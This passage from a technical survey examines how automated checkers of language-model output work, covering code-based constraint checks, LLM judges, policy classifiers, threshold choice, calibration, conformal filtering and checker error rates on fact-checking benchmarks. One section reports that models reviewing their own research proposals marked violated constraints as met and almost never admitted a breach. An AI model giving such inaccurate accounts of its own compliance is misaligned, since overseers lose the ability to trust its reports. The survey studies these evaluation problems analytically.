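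All 23 remaining false passes occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the text while copying it into the checking program, and the altered version met the requirement. Passing the original text directly to the program should avoid this. Sorting the constraints is a more basic difficulty. The smaller GPT-4o-mini put at least one constraint in the wrong group in 508 of the 820 cases. For example, it treated topics as countable and wrote programs that only looked for a word such as "education". With that model, the whole system did worse than a plain judge.

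*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested how often code and a judge, QwQ-32B, could pick which of two responses followed an instruction better. When the worse response broke a rule about length, format or keywords, code was correct in 60.6% of pairs and the judge in 31.5%. When it broke a rule about style or content, code was correct in 13.2% and the judge in 48.1%. Some of these figures are far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because a checker got no credit when it rated both responses the same. Using code for the countable rules and the judge for the others gave 58.1% overall, better than either alone.

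Benchmarks now often check some requirements with code and others with a language model. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses code to check formatting, vocabulary and syntax. It checks constraints on meaning, business rules and legal rules by prompting GPT-4o-mini separately about each one, and reports an agreement of 0.82 between GPT-4o-mini and human annotators.

Code can check fewer requirements than one might expect. For *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), Kruthof wrote 38 briefs for research proposals, with 234 constraints such as budget caps and minimum sample sizes. All were meant to be checkable from the text, but only 104 contained a number that a program could test. Those 104 did not include bans on particular terms. If a brief rules out brain imaging, a search for "brain imaging" will also flag a proposal that explicitly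 excludes it.

### Classifiers and written policies

Compliance with a rule against harassment can't be checked by counting, and the rule is hard to reduce to one sentence. The traditional solution is a classifier trained for that single requirement. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers collect thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe under a written policy and train the classifier on the labels. The classifier isn't given the policy itself, so it has to infer the boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common. It is fast and cheap to run, but it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

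A *policy classifier* reads the written policy each time it checks a text. This resembles the reversed entailment test, with a full policy in place of the one-sentence hypothesis. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, take a policy and a text, reason about them in writing and give a verdict. A gaming forum could write its own rule about posts that discuss cheating, see how the model applies it, and revise the wording without collecting new examples.

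OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested each model on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict on every policy was right. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. The general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and the models from which OpenAI built the two classifiers scored about 32%. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these figures suggest, because one wrong verdict makes the whole answer count as wrong. For instance, with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right on 47% of texts.

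OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy. The trained classifier therefore suits a stable requirement with plenty of examples, while the model that reasons from the policy suits one that is new or often changes. OpenAI uses both in its own products for subjects such as self-harm. A small classifier picks out the texts that touch on the subject, and a larger model checks those against the policy. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because the larger model reviews them, but any bad text the small classifier misses doesn't reach the larger model.

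Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check style and content requirements, using QwQ-32B's verdicts on responses to about 130,000 instructions. The checker worked about as well as QwQ-32B as a source of rewards for training a generator. This result is encouraging for small checkers, but it doesn't measure how often this one passes bad text or fails good text.

### One verdict per constraint

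A judge can check a new requirement without being trained on it, and it can take a long list of requirements. In *MCJudgeBench*, a judge receives an instruction, a response and a list of constraints, and labels each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no". Lee and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model write responses to 141 instructions. Human annotators labelled the 653 constraints and found 555 met, 33 partly met and 65 not met.

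A judge that always answered "yes" would therefore be right 85.0% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and only three of the eleven setups beat that figure. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%. The judges did clearly better than a constant "yes" on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, scoring between 0.44 and 0.64 compared with about 0.31. But most of them labelled a partly met constraint "yes" more often than "partial", which is a false pass if the requirement must be met in full.

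Two of the seven judges had few enough parameters to count as small checkers, although they were general-purpose models following a prompt, not entailment models. Qwen3.5-4B had an accuracy of 85.3% and a macro-F1 of 0.53, and Llama 3.2 3B had 77.0% and 0.44. Their verdicts were also unstable. When Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times with random sampling, Qwen gave at least two different labels to 24% of constraints and Llama to 35%, compared with 3% to 15% for the larger commercial models.

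Reordering the constraints, reformatting them or rearranging the prompt also altered 3% to 11% of judges' labels, even with random sampling turned off. The altered labels were about as likely to correct an error as to introduce one, so the changes do not show up in the average accuracy.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern of errors in *SEQUOR*. They took constraints from real conversations with chatbots, such as a demand that every response be snarky or contain no pronouns. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had two language models each write two answers to every pair, one that obeyed the constraint and one that deliberately broke it. Four judges then checked the answers. The judges passed only 0.7% to 1.7% of the answers that broke the constraint, but failed 8.9% to 15.1% of those that obeyed it.

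The design probably explains much of this. A model told to break a rule is likely to break it openly, whereas a model that fails by accident often comes close to obeying, so the low α is a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. The β may be too high, because a model told to obey sometimes fails, and Canaverde and colleagues checked only some of the answers by hand. They had also discarded constraints on which a panel of judges often disagreed, and three of the four judges tested were also on that panel.

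The violations in Kruthof's study were less obvious. Language models wrote research proposals from the 38 briefs, in some cases revising them over six turns while the user asked for more novelty or another component. Human raters and a judge model then marked each constraint as satisfied, stretched or violated. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, or GPT-5.4 where a Claude model had written the proposal. Of the 486 constraint items that both marked, the humans marked 61 (12.6%) as stretched or violated and the judge marked 26 (5.3%). The humans marked 27 items as outright violations, and the judge marked none.

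These percentages give a lower bound on one error rate, though they are not error rates themselves. If the human labels are right, the judge caught at most 26 of the 61 unmet constraints and passed at least 35, so α is at least 57%.

The human labels are open to dispute, because each was the median of three raters' marks and the raters differed greatly in strictness. On the same 55 proposals, one rater marked 31 violations and another marked 86. The judge, unlike the raters, also read a closing checklist in which the model reviewed its own compliance. Kruthof looked at 229 cases where a judge had found a constraint stretched or violated and the model's checklist covered that constraint. The model had marked the constraint as met in 223 of them and admitted a breach in none. These assurances may have swayed the judge, though a checklist could also contain details that would have changed a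 rater's mind.

The measured violation rate also depends on the judge. Opus 4.6 flagged at least one constraint as stretched or violated in 7.9% of the proposals that GPT-5.4 had revised under pressure. When GPT-5.4 judged the same proposals, it flagged 42.1% of them.

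## How is the score needed for a pass chosen?

The strictness of a judge such as Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 comes from the model and its instructions, and is hard to adjust precisely. A small checker is easier to adjust, because its user picks the threshold, and every rule for picking one trades false passes against false fails. Five rules are in common use:

| Rule | What it optimizes | What it needs |
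|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the score range | Nothing, but it avoids tuning | No labels |
| Best balanced accuracy | The sum of α and β | Labelled good and bad texts |
| Lowest expected cost | The total harm from both errors | The cost of each error, plus calibrated probabilities or a representative labelled sample |
| Cap on the false pass rate | β, with α held below a limit | Labelled bad texts, several hundred for a strict limit |
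| Two thresholds | The reliability of the automatic verdicts | Labelled texts, and people to decide the remaining cases |

Someone who wants to measure a generator rather than filter its output may instead pick a threshold at which false passes and false failures cancel out.

### The midpoint

*MiniCheck* sets the threshold halfway between the lowest and highest possible scores, which is 0.5 for most checkers. Earlier researchers had often tuned a threshold for each dataset, but Tang, Laban and Durrett wanted a checker that would work on a new task without labelled examples. They add that most checkers return scores near the ends of the range, so a small change in the threshold alters few verdicts.

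*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same with an 8-billion-parameter detector that scores each token. Moving either the detector's threshold or the threshold that defines the correct labels from 0.5 to 0.45 or 0.55 changed the results by at most 1.7 points on four mathematics and science benchmarks and at most 3.4 points on a financial benchmark.

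But this shows only that the midpoint is stable. If a checker gives good texts 0.99 and bad texts 0.90, every threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 passes everything, although a threshold of 0.95 would separate the two perfectly. *MiniCheck* reports the average balanced accuracy of several checkers at the midpoint and with a threshold tuned on each dataset:

| Checker | Midpoint | Tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
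| SummaC, learned version | 62.1% | 71.3% | 9.2 |
| MiniCheck, main model trained on entailment data alone | 59.9% | 69.1% | 9.2 |
| SummaC, simple version | 67.9% | 70.4% | 2.5 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 72.2% | 1.8 |
| MiniCheck, main model | 74.7% | 75.1% | 0.4 |

The second row changes the meaning of an earlier result. Without the synthetic training examples, the main model lost 14.8 points at the midpoint, but only 6.0 points with tuned thresholds. More than half of the examples' benefit therefore came from moving scores to the right side of 0.5, and tuning the threshold on a labelled validation set could have achieved the same effect without retraining. The rule for choosing the threshold can also change which checker looks better. SummaC's simple version beats the learned one by 5.8 points at the midpoint but loses by 0.9 after tuning.

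### The best balanced accuracy

The tuned thresholds in the table come from trying different values on labelled examples and keeping the one that does best. Many researchers describe this as maximizing the *Youden index*, 1 − α − β, which, like balanced accuracy, is highest at the threshold where α + β is smallest.

The rule does not determine how that sum is split between the two errors. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, used the Youden index to set a threshold for each of three tasks, with 1,000 labelled examples per task, and then tested on 2,000 more. For one checker, an entailment model with 184 million parameters, their figures imply an α of 38% and a β of 9% on answers to questions. On dialogue, the same model and rule gave an α of 22% and a β of about 50%.

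Tuning also fits the threshold to chance features of the sample. For the main MiniCheck model, the tuned threshold did worse than the midpoint on four of the ten test datasets. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) tuned a detector of malicious prompts five times, on different portions of the data. The best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while the F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. Any threshold in that range would probably have worked about as well, so the exact value that tuning picked means little.

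### The lowest expected cost

Neither rule considers what the errors cost. Suppose that p is the probability that a particular text is good. Then:

- expected cost of passing it = (1 − p) × cost(false pass)
- expected cost of failing it = p × cost(false fail)

Passing is the better choice when the first amount is smaller than the second. Adding p × cost(false pass) to both sides gives cost(false pass) < p × [cost(false pass) + cost(false fail)], so the rule is to pass the text when:

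- p > cost(false pass) / [cost(false pass) + cost(false fail)]

If a publisher thinks that printing an invented fact does nine times as much harm as discarding a good text, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the two errors are equally harmful, it is 0.5. Both thresholds assume that the score is the true probability that the text contains no invented facts.

Tuning for balanced accuracy also implies a relative weight for false passes and false fails. If π is the share of text that is good, α the false pass rate and β the false fail rate, the average loss per text is (1 − π) × α × loss(false pass) + π × β × loss(false fail). The threshold that minimizes this loss also minimizes α + β, and so maximizes balanced accuracy, only if a false pass is π/(1 − π) times as bad as a false fail. That ratio is nine to one when 90% of the text is good and one to one when half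 is. Someone who tunes for balanced accuracy accepts the ratio set by the share of good text, probably without noticing.

A user without reliable probabilities can add up the costs on a labelled sample instead. Suppose a lower threshold gives an α of 30% and a β of 10%, and a higher one gives an α of 10% and a β of 40%. With costs of 9 and 1, the totals for 1,000 summaries are:

| | 900 good summaries | 500 good summaries |
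|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 30 × 9 + 90 × 1 = 360 | 150 × 9 + 50 × 1 = 1,400 |
| Higher threshold | 10 × 9 + 360 × 1 = 450 | 50 × 9 + 200 × 1 = 650 |

The lower threshold gives less weighted error for the better generator, even though a false pass counts nine times as much as a false fail, because so few of that generator's summaries are bad. For the worse generator, the higher threshold gives less than half the weighted error of the lower one. The sample used to choose the threshold therefore has to contain good and bad texts in the same proportions as in actual use.

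### Turning scores into probabilities

The formula for p works only with *calibrated* scores, meaning that 80% of the texts that score 0.8 are good, 90% of those that score 0.9 are good, and so on. Calibration is different from accuracy. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier that gives every case the overall average as its score is perfectly calibrated. If 90% of summaries are good, a checker that scores every one 0.9 is calibrated but can't distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

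The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the scores into bins, often ten, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of texts in it that are good. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. An error of 0.1 means the scores are off by about ten percentage points on average. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that the result depends on the number of bins, and that a model that gives high confidence to every case can look well calibrated when nearly all the cases are good.

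Raw entailment scores are often poorly calibrated, for several reasons:

- Training rewards a model for pushing its scores toward 0 or 1.
- The training data has its own mix of labels. In the photo-caption dataset, writers produced one entailed caption for every two that were not, whereas 90% of a generator's claims may be supported.
- The checker usually takes the highest score over many chunks. Even if each chunk's score were a true probability, the highest of twenty would generally not be.

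*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested an entailment model on answers from four small language models. About 74% of its scores fell between 0.9 and 1.0 whether the answers were right or wrong, and its calibration error was 0.37. Cherif attributes this to the model giving high scores to fluent text.

The simplest correction is *temperature scaling*. A model computes an unbounded number for each label and then converts these numbers into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the numbers by a constant, T, before the conversion. *BiCon-Gate* (2026), which presents a system for checking facts in dialogue, fitted T on labelled conversations and got 4.96, a sign of severe overconfidence. In a model with two labels, this value turns a raw score of 0.99 into 0.72. A text would need a raw score of about 0.99998 to reach the publisher's threshold of 0.9.

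Overconfidence is common but not universal. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), the fitted T for a model called Laya was 0.469, so its probabilities had to become more extreme. Temperature scaling also leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged when there are two labels, so it can't help a checker like the learned version of SummaC, whose best threshold is far from 0.5.

*Isotonic regression* is more flexible. It replaces each score with the share of texts near that score that were good, adjusted so that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Huang, Yang and colleagues tried it in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) on an entailment model that compared sentences with radiology reports. They fitted the correction on half of the patient studies and tested it on the other half, where the calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.006.

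This is an impressive improvement, but about 45% of the sentences in the full test set contained errors that the dataset's makers had inserted. If real errors are rarer, the corrected probabilities will be too low. A probability calibrated at one value of π is wrong at another. Suppose that texts with a certain score are good 90% of the time when π is 90%. That score is equally common among good and bad texts, so it doesn't help tell them apart. If π falls to 50%, texts with that score will be good only half the time.

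Calibration also barely improves a checker's ability to tell good texts from bad, because it changes the scores but leaves their order nearly unchanged. In the Laya study, the area under the ROC curve for detecting the model's own errors rose only from 76.6% to 78.0%.

Scores that rank claims well can be useful even if they are poorly calibrated. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) scored claims by comparing them with other answers from the same model, and most of these scores were at best moderately calibrated. Even so, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the claims in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. However, this rule deletes half of the claims regardless of how many are wrong.

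### A cap on false passes

Some users can't quantify the harm of a false pass but can say how often they would tolerate one. They can collect bad texts, score them, and set the threshold high enough that no more than the tolerated share passes. They need good texts only to find out how this limit affects β.

A low rate in a small sample proves little. If the true α is 1%, the chance that a checker stops all of n randomly chosen bad texts is 0.99ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that α is below 1%, a user needs that chance to be 5% or less:

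- 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05
- n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The user needs 299 bad texts with no false passes, or 473 with one. A looser limit of 5% requires 59 bad texts with no false passes, and a stricter limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. The numbers are the same if the user sets the threshold at the highest score among the bad texts, so that all of them fail.

Bad texts are scarce when the generator is good. If π is 90%, finding 299 bad ones means labelling about 3,000 texts. The AggreFact-CNN test set has 57 bad summaries, so even if a checker stopped all of them, the result would support only the claim that α is below about 5%. The calculation also assumes that every label is correct. If one of the 299 texts labelled bad is actually good, and the checker rightly passes it, the claim fails.

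A strict cap on α can make a checker fail many good texts. If 2% of bad texts score higher than the median good text, holding α to 1% means failing more than half of all good texts. Users who worry more about false alarms may cap β instead, which is easier to test because it requires only good texts. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) sets this limit at 10%, using a calibration set of answers without hallucinations. Goehausen and Sousa allow their detector to flag at most 1% of harmless prompts, because they expect users to start ignoring alarms above roughly that rate.

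### An undecided band

With two thresholds, the checker passes texts above the upper one, fails those below the lower one, and leaves the rest to a person or a stronger judge. The cost rule can set both thresholds. If a false pass still costs 9, a false fail still costs 1, and a person can settle a case correctly at a cost of 0.5, then passing a text has a lower expected cost than review when (1 − p) × 9 < 0.5, or p > 0.944. Failing it has a lower expected cost than review when p × 1 < 0.5, or p < 0.5. A person should therefore review texts with p between 0.5 and 0.944. If a review cost more than 0.9, it would never be worthwhile, and the single threshold of 0.9 would be best.

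The thresholds can also be chosen to meet targets. The documentation for MAPIE, a Python library for choosing thresholds with statistical guarantees, includes a worked example called *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*. The scores estimate the chance that an answer is hallucinated, so low scores pass. The goal is to find thresholds that meet three targets with 90% confidence: at least 85% of passed answers are good, at least 80% of failed answers are bad, and at most 20% of answers are undecided.

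The library uses 1,000 labelled answers to pick thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5. With these thresholds, 92.9% of the new answers that pass are good, 87.3% of those that fail are bad, and 8.1% of all new answers are undecided. A simpler method allows no margin for chance and picks the thresholds that meet the targets on the labelled answers with the fewest undecided cases. It sets both thresholds at 0.4, so no answers are undecided, but only 80.6% of the answers that fail are bad. That is just above the target, and another sample could easily have fallen below it. The scores are simulated, so the figures illustrate the method and don't measure any real judge.

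An undecided band helps only with mistakes whose scores fall inside the band. If a checker, like Cherif's entailment model, is as likely to give 0.95 to a wrong answer as to a right one, most of its false passes will not reach the reviewer.

### Moving a threshold to new data

A threshold chosen on one set of texts may work poorly on another. In *MiniCheck*, checkers gained 9 points from a separate threshold for each dataset, which is some evidence of this because it shows that 0.5 did not suit every dataset. But the results don't show how well a threshold tuned on one dataset would have worked on another.

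Cherif tested that directly. Four language models answered 50 questions in each of three subject areas, and the share of hallucinated answers was 2.5% in commonsense, 74% in general knowledge and 93% in science. Cherif chose thresholds in each area that maximized F1 for finding hallucinations, then applied them in all three areas. The first three rows give the average F1 of six detection methods. The last row, which is not from Cherif's study, gives the F1 of a program that flags every answer without reading it:

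| Source of the threshold | Commonsense (2.5% bad) | General knowledge (74% bad) | Science (93% bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| General knowledge | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None: flag everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

F1 depends partly on how common hallucinations are, so the science threshold's drop from 0.85 to 0.06 on commonsense doesn't by itself show that the threshold transfers badly. The program that flags everything has no threshold to transfer, yet its F1 falls even further, from 0.96 to 0.05. Its F1 is 2q/(1 + q), where q is the share of bad answers, so only a change in that share can change its score.

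A checker that does read the answers has the same problem. If it passes 10% of bad answers (α) and fails 50% of good ones (β) in both areas, its F1 is 0.93 when 93% of answers are bad and 0.08 when 2.5% are. So nearly all of the apparent drop in performance could happen with no change in either error rate.

Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 can make a checker flag almost everything. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that when scores carry no information, flagging everything gives the highest expected F1. The scores from Cherif's six methods were close to uninformative, with areas under the ROC curve between 45% and 69%, so thresholds tuned on data where 93% of answers are bad probably flagged almost everything. In Faujdar and Kadvani's results on summaries, the measure with the highest F1, a word-similarity score called BERTScore, flagged 99% of the bad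 summaries and about 98% of the good ones.

The commonsense row is better evidence of a real transfer problem. Its threshold scored only 0.41 and 0.39 in the other two areas, where flagging everything would have scored 0.85 and 0.96, so it must have missed many bad answers. But only five of the 200 commonsense answers were bad, far too few to set a threshold reliably. Cherif concludes that each area needs its own threshold. That is probably right, but the cost calculation supports it better than this experiment does. Reporting α and β would have made the experiment more informative.

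### Conformal calibration

*Conformal* methods use a calibration set to choose a threshold with a guarantee about new cases, and they don't need the scores to be probabilities. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, studied a version that deletes doubtful claims from an answer instead of rejecting the whole answer:

1. Collect answers to n calibration questions, split them into claims, and label each claim true or false.
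2. Score every claim.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove all of its false claims. If the false claims score 0.8 and 0.3, this is 0.8, and any true claim that scores 0.8 or less is lost too.
4. Sort the n thresholds from lowest to highest. To keep the share of answers with a surviving false claim to ε, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
5. Delete every claim in a new answer that does not score above this threshold.

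With 50 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the position is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the method takes the 46th threshold. This guarantees that at least 90% of new answers will contain no false claim after the deletions.

The guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the new question could just as well have been one of the calibration questions. The threshold that the new answer needs is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 51 thresholds, so the chance that it is no higher than the 46th calibration threshold is at least 46/51, or 90.2%. The guarantee holds even if the scores are bad, but the method then has to delete more true claims.

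The conformal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets that someone might have drawn, so it is weaker than the earlier claim about 299 bad texts. A threshold set at the highest score among 99 bad texts keeps α to 1% on average, but an unlucky set of 99 can give a threshold with a higher α. It takes 299 bad texts to be 95% confident that the particular threshold in use keeps α to 1%.

An answer with no claims left also counts as correct. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how often answers kept at least one claim, and found that many kept none when the target was strict.

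One test broke the exchangeability assumption by taking the calibration claims from GPT-4 and the new answers from smaller open models. The share of answers free of false claims fell below the target, especially at strict targets and on mathematics problems. Some entailment-based scores still met the target when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but filtering with them removed many true claims, and the results changed with other models.

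In the other test, GPT-5-nano replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones. It kept a false claim only if it judged that it might have made that mistake itself. As it replaced more claims, the share of answers free of false claims dropped sharply below the target.

Chen and colleagues also added such claims to the calibration set, while 25% of the claims in the new answers were replacements. When replacements made up only 10% of the calibration claims, the results stayed far below the target. At 25% or more, the results reached the target, but many more answers were empty. The scores could not separate the plausible false claims from the true ones, so a threshold that removed the false claims also removed most of the others.

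The new answers in this test contained more false claims, and those claims were harder to detect. More false claims alone would be enough to break this guarantee, because it concerns whole answers, and an answer with more false claims has more chances to keep one. A cap on α would still hold in that case, because α is a rate among bad texts only. But it would fail if the kind of bad text changed, since a threshold set on clumsy errors can pass far more than 1% of convincing ones.

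## How often do small checkers err, and on which texts?

A checker's measured error rates depend on the texts used to test it, because some bad texts are far more convincing than others. Most published figures come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of human-labelled claims. One leading small checker passes 9% of the bad claims in one of the benchmark's datasets and 70% in another.

### The benchmark and its spread

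Tang, Laban and Durrett assembled LLM-AggreFact in 2024 from ten existing datasets, and it now has eleven. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains that each item consists of a source, a claim and a label for whether the source supports the claim. Linguists annotated the summaries of interviews and council meetings. Language models wrote nearly all the claims, and the errors in those claims are accidental.

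In five of the datasets, annotators could also mark a claim as partly supported. The benchmark counts these claims as unsupported, so an "unsupported" claim may be entirely invented or supported except for one detail. The leaderboard averages balanced accuracy over the datasets with equal weight, although WiCE has 358 test claims and RAGTruth has 16,371.

Godbole and Jia published both error rates for every dataset in January 2025. They used the benchmark's validation portion and divided RAGTruth into its four parts, which makes 14 datasets. These are their results for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B at a threshold of 0.5:

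| Dataset | Text checked | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 69.5% | 6.0% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 47.5% | 8.4% |
| RAGTruth, recent news | News summaries | 42.2% | 5.5% |
| RAGTruth, CNN/Daily Mail | News summaries | 36.9% | 6.5% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of council meetings | 36.3% | 9.4% |
| ClaimVerify | Search engines' answers and the pages they cite | 36.0% | 9.9% |
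| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 25.3% | 28.4% |
| RAGTruth, MS MARCO | Answers to search queries | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| LFQA | Long answers to general questions | 21.4% | 8.2% |
| RAGTruth, Yelp | Descriptions of businesses, written from data | 17.6% | 19.2% |
| REVEAL | Single steps of a model's reasoning | 15.0% | 6.0% |
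| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite | 13.7% | 15.7% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from ChatGPT's answers | 9.3% | 35.3% |

Balanced accuracy runs from 60.0% on ExpertQA to 89.5% on REVEAL. The main model in *MiniCheck* had a similar range on these datasets in 2024, from 59.0% to 86.2%. A checker can have similar balanced accuracy on two datasets but make different errors. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scores 77.1% on the council meetings and 77.7% on FactCheck-GPT, but its α on each dataset nearly equals its β on the other.

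The small checker's two rates differ by more than 20 points on seven of the 14 datasets. The larger rate is α on six of those seven, and five of the six consist of summaries. GPT-4-turbo, a judge and the other of the two best checkers that Godbole and Jia tested, also has a gap of more than 20 points on seven datasets.

A likely reason is that a summarizer works from the article, so its errors tend to be slips in otherwise accurate text. For FactCheck-GPT, ChatGPT answered questions from memory and evidence was added later, so a bad claim may have little to do with the evidence paired with it. That would make bad claims easy to reject and good ones hard to confirm.

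The highest figure in the table is also one of the least certain, because the AggreFact-CNN validation set has only 59 bad summaries. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B passed 41 of them. A 95% confidence interval for its α on this set runs from about 57% to 80%, so even at the low end the checker passes most bad summaries.

Smaller checkers differ in strictness. The RoBERTa version of MiniCheck, with 355 million parameters, has an average α of 24.4% and an average β of 29.0%, so it is stricter than its 7-billion-parameter successor. It fails 57% of the good claims in WiCE and 65% of those in ExpertQA. AlignScore, a model of the same size, passed 55 of the 59 bad summaries of news articles.

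### Opposite errors and different flags

On ExpertQA, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo have nearly equal balanced accuracy but nearly opposite errors, as described earlier. The small checker's false fails are concentrated in answers that GPT-4 wrote before a search found the evidence. The checker rejected 73% to 75% of the claims in these answers, while the annotators rejected 22% to 34%. When a system retrieved documents first and answered from them, the checker rejected 17% to 19% of the claims and the annotators 12% to 20%. Either the checker is too strict when the evidence fits a claim loosely, or the annotators accepted claims they knew to be true without finding them in the source.

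The two checkers also often flag different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap as the number of claims that both checkers flagged, divided by the number that at least one flagged. If each flags ten claims and six are the same, the overlap is 6/14, or 43%. The overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. It tended to be lowest where bad claims were rare.

Low overlap is partly a result of the checkers' error rates. In the earlier example of 1,000 summaries, a checker with an α of 30% and a β of 10% flags 70 bad summaries and 90 good ones. Two such checkers with independent errors would agree on only 58 of the 262 summaries that either one flagged, an overlap of 22%. An overlap of 40% or 50% may therefore mean that the two checkers share many of their mistakes. Low overlap matters most to a developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a generator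 gets wrong, because many of those claims would be different with another checker.

### Copied errors and fair paraphrases

Some kinds of ordinary text regularly fool checkers, even though nobody wrote the claims in this benchmark to do so. One kind is text that copies the source except for a small error. Suppose the source reads "The council approved the bridge on Tuesday by nine votes to two, after the treasurer objected to the cost", and the summary repeats this sentence with "mayor" in place of "treasurer". Of the 18 pairs of neighboring words in the summary, 16 also appear in the source.

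The opposite case is a faithful claim in new words. If the source reads "Rain forced the organizers to call off Saturday's match", then "The weekend game did not take place because of bad weather" is a fair summary, but the two sentences share no pair of neighboring words. A checker that relies on shared wording will tend to pass the false sentence about the mayor and fail the true one about the match.

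Godbole and Jia tested for this with the same measure, the share of a claim's word pairs that occur in the source (ROUGE-2 precision). They grouped the datasets by task, sorted the claims in each group into five bins from least to most overlap, and computed the error rates in each bin. All five checkers rejected more good claims when overlap was low and passed more bad claims when it was high. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the bad claims in the bin with the most overlap, so α there was about 50%.

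The table shows the same contrast between two sets of news summaries. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejects 28.4% of the good summaries in AggreFact-XSum, which are single sentences that Hobbs and Hinson describe as heavy paraphrases. It rejects only 6.0% of the good summaries in AggreFact-CNN, but it passes far more of the bad ones than it does in AggreFact-XSum.

These patterns don't prove that checkers count shared words, because a bad claim that copies nearly all its words from the source must contain a small error, and small errors are hard to spot by any method, including careful reading. The experiment by Lei and colleagues described earlier is stronger evidence because they changed the source and kept the claim the same. After they deleted a sentence that each claim depended on, the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck still passed about two-thirds of the claims it had passed before.

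### Easy and hard cases

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, asked how much of a checker's success could come from surface features alone. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels without reading either text. Its inputs were a few numbers:

- how many word pairs the summary and source share
- how many of the names and other entities in the summary appear in the source
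- how similar their sentences are in general meaning, according to an older language model
- what share of the summary's words and sentences are new
- how much shorter the summary is than the source

They then ran the network on new examples and labeled each one *easy* if the network was confident and right, *hard* if it was confident and wrong, and *medium* otherwise. The mayor sentence would probably be hard, because everything on the surface suggests that it is faithful.

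Ramprasad and Wallace ran six checkers, including SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a GPT-4o-mini judge, on the easy, medium and hard examples. All six were best at ranking good texts above bad ones on the easy examples. SummaC and QuestEval, an older checker that generates questions and compares their answers, did much worse on the medium ones. AlignScore, MiniCheck and the judge did better on the medium examples but still did poorly on the hard ones.

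The sorting somewhat exaggerates the effect. If a human label is wrong, surface features may well predict the correct label with confidence. The example then counts as hard, and even a perfect checker would be marked wrong on it. The result is still a reason to doubt average scores, because a benchmark with many easy examples gives high scores to checkers that rely only on surface features.

Shared wording can also be a sign of error. Faujdar and Kadvani used HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote plausible wrong answers on request. These shared more wording with the source than the right answers did. A program that measured only shared word sequences, and treated more sharing as a sign of error, reached an area under the ROC curve of 81.7% on questions, compared with 79.5% for the entailment model. A checker that had learned to treat shared wording as a sign of accuracy would do badly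 on this data, and one trained on this data might learn to flag accurate quotations as errors.

### Shortcuts in older entailment models

Researchers found similar shortcuts in entailment models years before MiniCheck. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the photo-caption pairs of Bowman and colleagues but gave it only the hypothesis, a setup called a *hypothesis-only baseline*. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows without seeing the premise, yet the classifier picked the right one of three labels for about 67% of the pairs, while guessing would get about a third right.

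Paid writers who needed a definitely false caption could write that nobody was in the picture, so words such as "nobody" became a sign of contradiction. A model could score well by learning the writers' habits.

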